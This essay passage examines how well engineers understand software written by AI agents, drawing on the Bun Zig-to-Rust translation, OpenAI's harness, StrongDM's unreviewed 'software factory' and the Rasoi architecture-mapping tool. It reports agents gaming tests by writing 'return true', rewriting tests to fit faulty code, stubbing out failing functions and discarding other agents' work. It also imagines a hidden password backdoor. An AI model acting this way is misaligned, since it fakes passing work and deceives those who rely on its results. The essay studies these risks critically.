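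It is also hard to tell how well the software works. Böckeler observed that OpenAI's controls mainly protect the code's internal quality, and she saw no verification of what the product does. Lopopolo does describe Codex running the application, reproducing bugs and filming the repaired version, but he gives no count of defects or failures. Böckeler also pointed out that OpenAI benefits if people believe AI can maintain code.

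### Whether the rules amount to understanding

The engineers do know the rules that their structural tests enforce, which helps with Naur's third ability, seeing where a change belongs. On the catering site, someone who had never opened the ordering code would still know that a new rule about late orders belongs in the Service layer. Because all domains have the same layers, an engineer who knows one can also find the corresponding code in another. The code will keep following these rules as long as the tests cover them, whereas a diagram can go out of date without anyone noticing.

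Böckeler wondered whether such structures might become the new level at which developers work. Programmers have made a similar move before, and few now read the machine code compiled from their programs. But a compiler produces that code by fixed rules, whereas an agent can write many different programs that pass every structural test.

Lopopolo compares himself to the technical lead of a 500-person organisation, who cannot study every pull request either. But that lead can usually ask a module's author, who remembers at least some of the reasons for its design. Codex has only what the repository contains, and the engineer who requested a module from it may never have read the code.

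The layers are also uniform, so knowing them doesn't help a developer understand how the menu differs from the ordering system. Both would have Types, Config and the rest. If the agent in the example had also shortened the notice from 48 hours to 24, the structural test would still have passed. An ordinary test might have failed, unless the agent had updated it to match. If no test failed, someone would have had to know why the limit was there to catch the change.

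Böckeler's dashboard shows that a codebase can have such rules and still be badly organised. After building most of it without reviewing the design, she had an AI model examine how well its parts were separated. The model found login code in a component that was only meant to connect other parts, where a developer could easily overlook it. It also explained why a change to how users choose dates had affected more than 40 files. She had introduced the layer rules about halfway through, so some of these problems may be older, but the rules had not exposed them. They can cover only imports, file names and folders. She worries that such automatic checks create a "false sense of security".

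In her fuller treatment, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), Böckeler concludes that such checks reliably catch architectural drift and duplicated code, but that neither they nor AI reviewers reliably catch misunderstood instructions or unnecessary features. She adds that an agent does not know which conventions the system depends on and which are just habit. A developer who knows only the enforced rules does not know this either.

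The rules therefore give engineers part of the architecture-level knowledge they need, but little of what Naur meant by a theory. The people who devised the rules presumably know why they chose them, but engineers who joined later may not. The team could easily test how well an engineer knows the architecture. Before Codex starts a task, the engineer could list the packages it will have to change, then compare the list with the diff afterwards. Frequent mismatches would indicate that the engineer's mental model was out of date.

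### Coherence over years

Lopopolo acknowledges that the team does not know how well the architecture of a fully agent-generated system stays coherent over years. By his count, the project was about nine months old when he gave his London talk. OpenAI released several better models in that time, so nobody can say how much of the success was due to the harness. He also warns other teams not to expect the same results without a similar investment.

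Teams with older software may find the approach especially hard to copy. OpenAI's engineers could choose their layering rules at the start, whereas an old codebase may break such rules in thousands of places. Böckeler remarks that the teams that most need a harness have the hardest time building one.

The engineers who designed the architecture were also still there to explain it. If they leave, the product could decay much as the compiler in Naur's story did. The structural tests can still block forbidden dependencies, but they cannot stop agents from adding features that respect the layers yet make no sense in the design.

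## The translation of Bun from Zig to Rust in eleven days

Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside a web browser, installs the libraries they need, and runs their tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, depends on it. Unlike the OpenAI team's project, which started with an empty repository, Bun was five years old and had maintainers who knew it well when Anthropic's Claude translated it from Zig to Rust in May 2026.

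Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, supervised the translation and describes it in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). He discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. His account is the most detailed one available, but his employer sells the model he praises.

Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. In Zig, programmers must release each piece of memory when the program no longer needs it. Bun's programmers sometimes forgot to do this, released the same memory twice, or used it after releasing it, which caused memory leaks and crashes for users. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects ordinary code that uses memory after its release. Sumner estimates that translating Bun by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the codebase about a year, with no time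 for fixes or new features, and says it would never have happened.

### How the agents worked

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide, which The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts at 600 lines. Agents then went through Bun's data structures and recorded in a table how long each piece of memory must last.

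For a trial run, agents translated three of the 1,448 files. One agent wrote each translation, two reviewed it for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the diff but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case that Sumner shows, the new code asked a library to close a connection, then immediately released the connection's memory. Because the library closes connections a moment later, it would have used the released memory and then released it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the error.

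Sumner then ran about 50 such workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 agents working at once. Two minutes into the full translation, agents began to disrupt each other's work with commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes. Later, when they had to make the code compile, some replaced functions that didn't compile with empty ones. Sumner's policy was to correct the process rather than the code, so he banned the commands and told the fault-finders to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

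Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the agents could run them on the Rust version too. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million checks. The agents fixed the failures until the whole suite passed on Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two types of processor. The work would have cost a customer about $165,000. Sumner merged the translation on 14 May in a single pull request that added 1,009,272 lines.

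### What Sumner read

On most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the workflows and read their output for signs of trouble. He read over the porting guide and the memory table. He reviewed the pull request mainly by checking that the fault-finding agents caught real differences between the Zig and the Rust and enforced those two documents. He also read "a lot of the code" side by side with the original. Before merging, he checked that the tests were actually running and tried some commands himself. *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* (michaellady, 2026), an outsider's analysis that AI agents helped to research, reports that no other person approved the pull request.

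Sumner does not say how much of the code he read, but it can't have been most of it. At 400 lines an hour, someone reading day and night for eleven days would have covered about 106,000 lines, roughly a tenth of the total. Comparing a translation with its original may go faster than ordinary review, but Sumner also had 64 agents to supervise. He based his confidence on the tests and on a sample of the agents' reviews.

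### How much of the old mental model carried over

Sumner wanted his team to be able to maintain the Rust code, so he kept Bun's architecture and had the agents translate file by file. The Rust would then look like a mechanical conversion of the Zig, and the team could make it more like normal Rust later. He prints part of one function in both languages, and the comments and the order of the checks are the same. He argues that anyone who understands the Zig code will also understand the Rust version.

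Much of what Naur called a theory probably survived the translation. Liu (2026), in *My Thoughts on Bun's Rust Rewrite*, points out that Bun's architecture, data structures and low-level design took shape in Zig, and people who had worked on that version were still on the team. They would still know which part of Bun does what, why someone built it that way, and where a new feature belongs. If an agent translated the catering website the same way, its owner would still look for the 48-hour rule in the ordering service and remember that the kitchen needs time to buy ingredients.

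Developers of new software don't have this head start. Lopopolo notes that his team at OpenAI had no earlier human-written code to build on, so his engineers had to learn whatever they know about the system while Codex was building it. They also had no finished program to show how the new one should behave.

Old knowledge can mislead as well as help. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. This is a simplified version of one of them:

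```text
Zig:    assert(addFile(name) == expected)
Rust:   debug_assert!(add_file(name) == expected)
```

In Zig, the program adds the file and then checks the result. Rust leaves the whole second line out of the version that users receive, so the program never adds the file. For some projects, this broke the feature that updates a web page while a developer edits its code. A maintainer who assumed that the Rust line worked like the Zig line would not have noticed the error.

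Another regression was easier to spot by reading. An agent had set a limit to 64 where the Zig code had 2,048, and noted in a comment that the number was a stand-in. Bun could therefore handle only about 270,000 file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit. Someone comparing this line with the original would probably have noticed the change, but it got past two fault-finding agents, the tests and Sumner's own sample.

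The translation also changed some of the structure. The Zig version compiled as one unit, but Sumner split the Rust version into about 100 packages so that it would compile faster. Rust does not allow circular dependencies between packages, so agents decided where to move the code that would have caused them. Maintainers had to learn the new package boundaries and Rust's rules about memory.

The main codebase no longer contains the written reasons for many of these choices, which in Storey's terms is avoidable intent debt. michaellady found that the team deleted the porting guide, the memory table and several lists of known faults just before the merge, and that the main history shows the whole translation as one commit. The files survive elsewhere, but a maintainer or agent who looks only at the current code won't find them.

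### Whether the tests were good enough

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, published the best-known objection the day after Sumner's account appeared. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks how the tests can be sufficient for a million lines of unreviewed code if they had let through so many bugs in the Zig code. Kelley had long thought Bun badly engineered and had fallen out with Sumner, so he is no more neutral than Sumner. He also disputes Sumner's claim that the team had been fuzzing the Zig version (feeding it random input to provoke crashes).

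AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) replies that the work was serious engineering, and cites the porting guide, the trial run, the fault-finding agents and the repeated testing. This evidence answers a charge of carelessness better than it answers Kelley's question. A stronger reply is that the tests had a narrower purpose than Kelley implies. They had to show that the Rust version does what the Zig version did, and the Rust compiler was supposed to deal with the memory bugs the tests had missed.

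Even so, the tests did not fully do this narrower job, as the 19 regressions show. michaellady also reports that agents studied the compiled machine code and found 23 places where the compiler had produced wrong instructions because the Rust code broke one of the language's assumptions. The analysis concludes that the tests alone could not be relied on to catch faults of this kind. It recommends running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the results to reveal differences that no existing test covers.

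The team also adjusted some tests in the last two days before the merge, and michaellady suspects it of fitting them to the new code. Sumner says the team didn't skip or delete any tests. At least one adjustment seems legitimate. The test originally passed only if Bun gave an error when reading a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, but the Rust version used less memory per level and read the file without an error. Still, someone had to understand why that test existed to judge whether changing it was right.

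### The fault in "safe" code

On 15 May, the day after the merge, a user reported that the new code failed basic checks with Miri, a tool that runs Rust code to look for undefined behaviour (wiggels-dev, 2026). A program has undefined behaviour when it does something the language sets no rules for, so it may crash, return nonsense or appear to work.

Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* explains the example in the report. A part of Bun called PathString stores the memory address of a piece of text. If another part of the program releases that memory, PathString can still return a reference to it. Rust's compiler normally prevents this, but programmers can switch off some of its protection by marking code as "unsafe". Here, a function contained unsafe code but was declared safe to call. A proposed fix, described in abhay-byte's *Bun Rust Rewrite*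 (2026), marks the function itself as unsafe to warn anyone who calls it.

One commenter on Hacker News replied that such wrong labels are to be expected in an early translation from a language without Rust's checks, and that a team can correct them later, though merging the code in that state was a bit strange. The reply is fair for users, because the first stable release was still three months away. The label matters more for maintainers, because Rust programmers take "safe" to mean that they need not check how a function handles memory. Someone who relies on a wrong label has a wrong mental model of the code, and the Zig version had no such labels. By July, about 4% of the Rust code was inside blocks marked unsafe, and the team was running Miri on a growing part of the rest.

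### Bun since the merge

Users seem to have had little trouble. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June. Sumner reports that it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) searched his copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files, which supports the claim that Anthropic had shipped the Rust version. Prisma (2026), which hosts customers' applications, had struggled with memory leaks in the old version and with database connections that did not recover after a pause. Prisma tested the Rust version on the same problems and found that it "handled them perfectly".

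Sumner had announced the first stable release, Bun 1.4, for 7 July, but it appeared on 20 August. The release notes from Bun (2026) list more than 2,900 fixed issues, but these include everything fixed since version 1.3.0, which was still in Zig. In July, Sumner had counted 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version but not in the Rust one. Seven weeks after the stable release, Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) listed another 166 fixed issues and a new tool that checks TypeScript programs for errors.

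The project can clearly still change its software, which Storey's students could not, but it is less clear how much its human maintainers contribute to those changes. In a critical post in August, *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a long-time user, counted the past month's commits. An automated account called robobun had made 15,800, another automated account 1,600, and Sumner 790. Many of these commits may never reach the product, since more than 5,000 pull requests were open. Piirainen also quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude", whereas six months earlier they came from people prompting Claude.

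If that is accurate, Claude was already writing most changes to Bun around February, before the translation, so the maintainers may already have had gaps in their understanding of the Zig version. However well they understood the code in May, the agents have since changed it faster than anyone could read the changes. A commenter in the forum thread *Few big popular projects use Zig* called the new version 960,000 lines that nobody understands. That is too strong, given how closely the new version followed the old one, but the commenter reasonably asked when the maintainers will know it as well as they knew the Zig version.

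Sumner's only direct evidence is his statement that the new codebase feels very similar to him and the team. The team could test this much as OpenAI's team could, by asking maintainers to predict which files a bug involves before they look at the code. If those who knew the Zig version did much better than newcomers, their understanding of it would still be useful. The team could repeat the test every few months to see how fast the advantage fades, particularly as they rewrite the code to look less like Zig.

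Willison quotes the programmer Paul Dix, who rejects the view that the translation was easy because the agents had an old version to compare against. Dix argues that with a good verification system and proper direction, AI can keep refining complex software until it works. Bun's record since May supports him, but Bun's maintainers had learned its design by working on it for years. The Pragmatic Engineer's conditions for repeating the feat include an engineer who knows the codebase very well and an extremely robust test suite.

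### GitHub's slower rewrite

GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust in the same year, and its team took on the new code piece by piece. In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) reports that agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000. One engineer, Stephen Toub, led the work, and colleagues reviewed it and built the parts that connect the new code to other software. GitHub advertised the migration as the work of one engineer and a team of agents, which Jovanović considers true only in a narrow sense. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says, as Sumner does, that nobody could have afforded such a rewrite before agents.

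According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub merged the rewrite in 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. A bridge between the two languages let old and new parts run together. GitHub (2026) announced that by late August, Copilot's command-line program was running on the Rust version, while its terminal interface remained in TypeScript. Sumner had rejected this gradual approach for Bun because it requires temporary connecting code that the team later has to remove.

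Jovanović stresses that people at GitHub did not read everything either. The average pull request had more than 6,000 lines, at least 15 times the size at which reviewers' effectiveness drops steeply. At the reading speed assumed for Sumner, reading all 800,000 lines would have taken between three and four people working full time for the whole 14.5 weeks. But colleagues other than Toub did review the work, and when something broke after a merge, the team could search one recent piece instead of a million new lines. They also had more than three months to get used to the Rust code while part of the system was still in the language they knew.

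## StrongDM's rule that no person reviews the code

GitHub's engineers could not read all of their new code, and OpenAI's team made human review optional. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a small team at StrongDM with two stricter rules: people must not write code, and they must not review it. StrongDM sells software that controls access to a company's databases, servers and other sensitive systems.

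Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and then its chief technology officer, formed the team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan on 14 July 2025. When earlier models worked on a program for a long time, their mistakes piled up until the program collapsed. In late 2024, after Anthropic updated Claude 3.5, McCarthy noticed that long runs had begun to make programs more correct. The ban on hand-written code began with a hunch that such a model might get quite far on its own.

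Simon Willison visited the three-person team in October 2025. He recalls in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking* (2026) that they already had a working coding agent, imitations of half a dozen outside services, and a swarm of simulated users. Their software managed user permissions across connected services. Willison remarked that security software was the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code.

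The ban probably never covered all of StrongDM's software. StrongDM's *Products* lists three components from what the team called its software factory: a store for agents' working records, an identity system for people and agents, and Attractor, the team's coding agent. In *How to Build Your Own Software Factory*, Chauhan (2026) recalls that other engineers at work kept asking how the approach would apply to their main codebase, so they apparently weren't using it there yet.

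### From specification to satisfaction score

The work starts with a specification of what the software should do. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, this can be as little as a few sentences or a screenshot. Agents then write the code and run it without a person stepping in.

At first the team relied on ordinary tests, but the agents cheated. An agent could make a narrow test pass by writing `return true`, which reports success without doing anything. It could also rewrite a test to match faulty code, because the tests were in the same codebase.

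The team replaced these tests with scenarios, which describe how a user completes a task from start to finish. The team often keeps scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agent can't see them. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set in machine learning, the examples that researchers leave out of training so they can test a model on something new. Willison likens the approach to hiring an outside testing team, which is expensive but very effective.

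Many scenarios involve other companies' services, such as Okta, which manages employees' accounts and logins, and the messaging service Slack. The team had agents build working imitations of these services, called digital twins. Willison understood that the agents worked from each service's public technical documentation. Taylor later added that he aimed for full compatibility with the popular libraries for connecting to the real service. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team also compared each twin with the live service until it found no more differences. The twins let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour and simulate failures that it could not safely cause in the real services.

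An AI model then judges the results. Some of the team's software itself contains AI and may respond differently each time, so a single pass or fail says little. The team uses a score called satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user ÷ all observed runs

The results go back to the agents, which revise the code until the hidden scenarios pass and keep passing.

### One scenario, as an illustration

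The following example is invented. Suppose the specification requires the software to remove people from private Slack channels within five minutes after their company deactivates them in Okta. A hidden scenario might be:

```text
Dana, a contractor, belongs to three private Slack channels.
On Friday afternoon her manager deactivates her Okta account.
Within five minutes, Dana can no longer read the channels.
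Her colleagues keep their access.
```

The testing program sets up a fictional company in the Okta and Slack twins, deactivates Dana and records what happens. Code that just said `return true` would fail, because Dana would still be in the channels. The program repeats the scenario 50 times with variations. According to the judging model, 41 of the runs would satisfy the manager, a score of 82%. In six of the nine failed runs, the Slack twin was too busy to respond and the software did not retry. In the other three, an automatic rule put Dana back into a channel. The agents add retries and handle the rule, and the next version's score rises to 98%, or 49 runs out of 50.

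Somebody has to decide whether 98% is enough. It might be for a search box, but here a failed run could mean that a former contractor can still read private messages. That failure lowers the score no more than a confusing confirmation message does. McCarthy gives no minimum score, and Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that no industry standard defines one.

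The hidden scenarios also become less independent with use. In machine learning, a holdout set loses its value if researchers keep adjusting the model to do well on it. StrongDM's agents revise the code until the scenarios pass, so the results guide their changes even if they never see the scenarios' text. If an agent learns that a rule put Dana back, it may block that rule and overlook a similar one. How much this matters depends on how much the feedback reveals. The team could keep a second set of scenarios to run only before a release.

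### Adding a feature, explaining a failure, finding a flaw

StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the code to the weights of a neural network, the numbers learned in training. Nobody reads the weights, and people judge the model by what it does. The team knows how the software should behave, because they specify it, and how it has behaved in the scenarios, but not how the code produces that behaviour. In Naur's terms, they can relate the program to the world outside it but can't say what each part of the code does or why it is built that way.

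This knowledge helps a lot when someone wants a new feature. Suppose a customer asks for departing contractors to keep their access for 30 days to hand over their files. Whoever wrote Dana's scenario would see the conflict at once and could agree with the customer on which contractors the exception covers. The agents would then decide where the change belongs in the code, and running the old scenarios would show whether it broke anything they cover. However, Naur's group B also made additions that could have worked but damaged the program's structure. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Software factories and the agentic moment* reported that the less they inspect the model's work, the more tangled the code becomes, and that agents then use more computing time to change it. StrongDM's team was less than seven months old when it published its method, so it was too early to tell whether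 its code would stay easy to change.

Explaining a failure is harder. Suppose a customer finds that a contractor read a private channel two days after leaving. The team can replay the events on the twins and vary them until it finds the conditions that produce the failure. An agent can then read the code and propose a cause. The team can test the predictions of that explanation, for example by checking that the failure disappears when the agent removes the supposed cause. But a repair that works doesn't prove that the explanation was complete, and the customer will want to know who else kept access. If the twins don't reproduce the failure, the team has to rely on records from the live system or start reading unfamiliar code.

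The code can still be read when such software fails, so Stanford Law School goes too far in fearing that nobody will know why it failed or how to fix it. *Inspectable substrate, not supervision, defeats the blackbox problem* argues that people and AI models can both read code, unlike neural network weights, which are opaque to everyone. StrongDM's team has chosen not to read the code and could change its mind in an emergency, but its engineers would then have to step in as unprepared as the plant operators Bainbridge described.

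The team's knowledge helps least with a flaw that no scenario covers. Another Hacker News commenter gave the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into an ordinary form. If the code pastes that text into its own command, the database may carry out the attacker's instructions. Every scenario that enters an ordinary name would still pass. The commenter argued that testers look for such a flaw only if they understand the code. However, SQL injection is so well known that a tester could try it on any form, and StrongDM lists adversarial use among the things a team can feed into its process.

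A less familiar flaw would be much harder to find from outside. For example, an agent might make the software accept any request that contains a certain 20-character password during testing, and never remove this shortcut. No realistic number of scenarios would include the password by chance, but a person or an AI model that read the line would probably notice it immediately.

### Whether an agent is like a compiler

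The main argument for leaving code unread is that programmers already trust compilers without reading the machine code they produce. Haldar argues that programming has always advanced through abstractions, which let people safely forget the details underneath. He adds that people have to forget those details to understand a system, because their theory of it has to fit in their heads.

The usual reply is that a compiler follows a defined language, while an agent's answers vary. The definition matters more than the variation, because two compilers can also produce different machine instructions from the same source code. The language definition determines what the program must do, apart from exceptions such as the undefined behaviour in Bun's Rust code. For example, if a program compares a number of hours with 48, any correct compiler must preserve that comparison.

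An English sentence specifies much less. If the catering website must refuse orders "at less than 48 hours' notice", the agent has to decide whether the period ends when the food arrives or when the kitchen starts cooking. Another agent that rebuilds the site from the same sentence may decide differently. Making the agent make the same choice every time would not help, because nobody on the team would have considered the question.

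Scenarios can settle such questions one at a time. One Hacker News commenter argued that StrongDM's specifications and scenarios are really its code, since people write and manage them. On this view, the team can understand its software without reading its code, much as other programmers understand theirs without reading machine instructions. This is convincing for behaviour that the scenarios specify, but for everything else the team depends on choices that the agent made and nobody has seen.

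Haldar accepts that in most cases people can't yet throw away an agent's code and confidently regenerate it from the specification, but he thinks they already can for some kinds of application. StrongDM took roughly this approach when it published Attractor. The repository contains three documents that specify the program, and a note telling readers to give them to a coding agent.

### Lost detail as leverage

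Haldar also objects to the word "debt" in "cognitive debt", because it makes the loss of detail sound like a mistake. Mortgages let people buy houses decades before they could pay in cash, and financiers call borrowing leverage. A startup that is still looking for customers may sensibly accept messy code to try out ideas faster. By the same reasoning, it might accept code that nobody understands, because the founders will never need that understanding if customers reject the product.

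As Haldar says, leverage multiplies losses as well as gains. A team that takes on debt in its code needs some idea of how much it has, and a team that never looks at the code has trouble estimating this. StrongDM also seems a poor candidate for taking on a lot of debt because one hidden flaw in its product could expose many customers' systems at once.

Another of Haldar's points supports StrongDM's case more strongly. He applies Bainbridge's doubts about human monitors to coding agents that are almost good enough. If he is right, a tired engineer who approves thousands of lines is a weak safeguard, and the time may be better spent on scenarios. In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, Osmani (2026) advises teams to keep reviewing code but focus on places where automatic checks break down or a choice affects how easy the code will be to maintain.

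### When the writer and the judge share a blind spot

StrongDM's method relies on AI models to write the code and to judge it. Stanford Law School objects that a test is useful because the tester's assumptions and mistakes differ from the author's. If the same model does both jobs, it may miss the same problem twice.

Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes that show up in the scenario runs, and the judging model overlooks one in ten at random. Ten mistakes get through, and a second, independent judgement would reduce them to about one. Now suppose 20 of the 100 come from a misunderstanding that the judging model shares. It approves those 20 every time and overlooks eight of the other 80, so 28 get through. A second judgement reduces the total to about 21, but further judgements cannot bring it below 20.

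In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026), a programmer who has also stopped reading code, has models from several companies review each change because he thinks different models share fewer blind spots. They can still all agree on the wrong thing if the specification is wrong, so he writes the requirements himself and tries out the finished software as a user would. StrongDM's team used several models in different roles, but McCarthy does not say whether the judging model was different from the one that wrote the code.

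The twins can also contain the same error as the software. Suppose the real Slack kept a removed user's phone connected for another hour and its documentation did not mention this. Agents working from the documentation would build a twin that disconnects the phone at once, and software that relies on this. Dana's scenario would pass even though a real removed user could keep reading for another hour. The team's comparisons of the twins with the live services are the best protection, because the live services don't depend on the model's assumptions. The team has to keep making these comparisons because the services change. Chauhan's list of ways the method can fail includes a twin that drifts away from the real service and a check that tests the wrong thing.

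Willison called the visit a glimpse of one possible future of software development. He thought other teams could learn from StrongDM how to have agents prove that their code works, but he had doubts about the cost. McCarthy had suggested that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models had room for improvement. Willison estimated this at $20,000 a month, and wrote that the method would interest him far less if it really cost that much.

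### The team and product since February 2026

StrongDM was being sold to Delinea, another access-security company, when McCarthy published his account on 6 February. Delinea had announced the purchase in January, according to the deal database Datasite (2026), and completed it on 5 March. *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026) describes what the combined software does but does not mention the factory. McCarthy has since left. According to a conference biography on Sched, he is now founder and chief executive of Diffusion, where he works on software factories for "high-consequence settings".

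At least one of the factory's products was still available after the sale. In March, Yubico (2026), which makes hardware security keys, announced that customers could use its technology with StrongDM's identity system inside Delinea's platform. In July, Delinea launched controls that check each action of an AI agent before it happens (Lagonsin, 2026, *Delinea launches runtime authorisation for AI agents*). It is unclear whether Delinea kept the ban on human code review.

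Chauhan's advice in May was milder than the February rules. He prefers to let obvious changes through and have risky ones wait for a person. He wants each pull request to include the diff, evidence that the problem existed and is now gone, and a note on what remains uncertain. A reviewer can then ask, without studying every line, whether the change does the right thing. He also warns of a queue of pull requests that nobody really reads, and tells engineers they are "still on the hook for what ships".

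McCarthy's account contains no satisfaction scores, defect counts or record of failures, so outsiders can't tell how well the method worked. One former customer wrote on Hacker News that they would never recommend StrongDM again, but they were reacting to the rules, not to a fault in the product. *Delinea joins Anthropic project to test identity security* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in September Delinea began using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 to look for flaws in its own code, including the parts that store passwords and manage connections. If this includes code from the factory, an AI model is now inspecting code that StrongDM's team had decided to judge only by its behavior.

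## Rasoi, a tool that maps structural changes made by agents

StrongDM's team knew how its software behaved, but not how its parts fitted together. A map of the parts could help people understand some of that structure without reading the code. Rasoi, a research prototype that Sahni and colleagues at Columbia University described in 2026, has the coding agent draw such a map after each edit, then shows what changed from the previous one. Rasoi builds on an old method for comparing a developer's picture of a system with its code, and on a common way of drawing software at several levels of detail.

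### Comparing a sketch with the code

Engineers often sketch a system as boxes and arrows, and these sketches are almost always inaccurate, as Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan observed in *Software Reflexion Models* (1995). In their method, a developer draws the modules of a system and the calls they expect between them, and lists which files belong to which module. A program then extracts the real calls from the source code and compares them with the drawing to produce a software reflexion model.

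One developer who tried it was an expert on how Unix operating systems manage memory but had never studied NetBSD, which is one of them. His modules included Pager, which moves data between memory and disk, VMPolicy, which decides what to move out when memory runs short, and FileSystem, which manages files.

| Connection | Did he expect it? | Is it in the code? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMPolicy calls Pager | Yes | Yes | Match ("convergence") |
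| FileSystem calls Pager | No | Yes | Surprise ("divergence") |
| Pager calls FileSystem | Yes | No | Absence |

He looked up the calls behind the surprise and concluded that FileSystem contains optimisations that rely on information from Pager. Anyone who plans to change either module needs to know this. NetBSD had about 250,000 lines of code, but once the program had extracted the calls, he completed several rounds of comparison in an hour.

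Murphy and colleagues also examined a compiler that students at the University of Washington found hard to change. They found surprises between almost every pair of modules, which partly explained the difficulty. Storey might have learned from a similar comparison how much of her students' trouble came from bad structure.

An absence is harder to interpret, because the developer may have left some files off the list. The program also has no information about what the modules are for, so the developer has to decide whether an unexpected result is a fault.

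### The four levels of the C4 model

A drawing with a box for every function would be unreadable for a large system, and one with three boxes would hide most of what a reviewer needs. The C4 model, which Simon Brown developed while teaching software architecture and named in 2011, therefore has four kinds of diagram. The C4 model's *Introduction* compares them to zooming in and out of an online map. For the catering website, they might show the following:

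1. **System context:** the whole website as one box, with the customers who use it and outside services such as the mail provider and the card company.
2. **Containers:** the applications and data stores that must be running, such as the order form in the customer's browser, the program on the server, and the database.
3. **Components:** groups of related code inside one container. The server program might have components for request handling, notifications and payments.
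4. **Code:** the functions and classes inside one component.

Drawing the components takes judgement. The C4 model's *Component* page uses a pet clinic website as an example, leaving out classes that only hold data or do minor tasks and grouping most of the rest. It notes that the right way to group code varies between codebases. Two people, or two runs of an AI model, can therefore draw different but valid maps of the same code.

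### How Rasoi makes and compares its maps

Developers rarely keep hand-drawn diagrams current. *LLM-based Automated Architecture View Generation* (Sathvika, Dhar and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) cites an analysis of about 15,000 architecture diagrams from open-source projects, which found that 75% never changed after their creation. Rasoi's maps stay current because the agent draws a new one each time.

To set up Rasoi, a developer copies its rules into the coding agent's instructions. After an edit, the agent goes through the codebase and writes a file that lists the people and outside systems, the containers, the components, and arrows showing where data or requests flow. Each item has an identifier that should stay the same from one version to the next. A validator checks the file, and Rasoi compares it with the previous version.

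Suppose the owner of the catering website asks for text-message reminders. In simplified form, the comparison might look like this (the example is invented):

```text
+ Text messages                        added
~ Notifications                        modified
- Kitchen summary                      removed
+ Notifications -> Text messages       added
- Request handling -> Kitchen summary  removed
```

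The owner would expect the new component and the change to notifications. But nobody asked the agent to remove the summary of orders that the kitchen receives each morning, so the owner would investigate that line.

Rasoi displays these changes in colour on the map and counts them in a legend. The developer starts at the context level and can open a box to see the containers and components inside it. To keep the map readable, Rasoi shows only the main modules and the explicit relationships between them.

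### Whether the map can be wrong

The program that extracted NetBSD's calls followed fixed rules. In Rasoi, the agent that changed the code also writes the map, and it can make mistakes in both. The validator presumably checks only the file's format, since it has no independent list of the real connections. Sahni and colleagues do not report checking the maps against the code.

Other experiments suggest that a model's map of a codebase can omit connections or include false ones. *Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) had AI models explore artificial codebases of about 30 files and regularly write down the connections they had found. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found only about half of the connections, although 98% of those it reported were correct. GPT-5.3-Codex found about 60%, but only about 78% of those it reported were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro at one point dropped 12 correct connections from its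 list although the code had not changed, which Rasoi would display as 12 deletions.

These results are preliminary, and better models have appeared since. Sapunov also limited the models to 20 actions, such as opening a file, whereas an agent working with Rasoi can read more. But reading more does not always help. GPT-5.3-Codex drew worse maps when it received all the files at once.

In AI-drawn architecture diagrams, arrows seem to be less reliable than boxes. Storck, Eisenreich and Wagner (2026), in *Recovering Software Architecture Intent from Historical Work Items using Generative AI*, had GPT-5.1 draw C4 diagrams of two projects ten times from the same planning records, without the code. The number of boxes usually varied by about one, but the number of arrows in one diagram ranged from 7 to 18, partly because the model sometimes drew a request and its reply as one arrow and sometimes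 as two. In *CIAO* (2026), developers rated AI-written architecture documentation as accurate overall, but some found arrows that should not exist. An agent may therefore add a new arrow to Rasoi's map even if the code has not changed.

Sapunov suggests having an ordinary program extract the import statements, in which one file names another that it uses, and leaving the rest of the map to the AI model. About a third of the connections in the test codebases did not appear in any import statement, so the program could not map everything. But the part it did map would not depend on the agent's account of its own work.

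### A week with twelve developers

Sahni and colleagues had 12 regular users of coding agents try Rasoi on their own projects for seven days. Nine were students, mostly doctoral students in computer science, and the projects ranged from a portfolio website to a plasma physics simulation. The researchers asked participants about their experience every day, interviewed them at the end, and had them rate statements about the tool.

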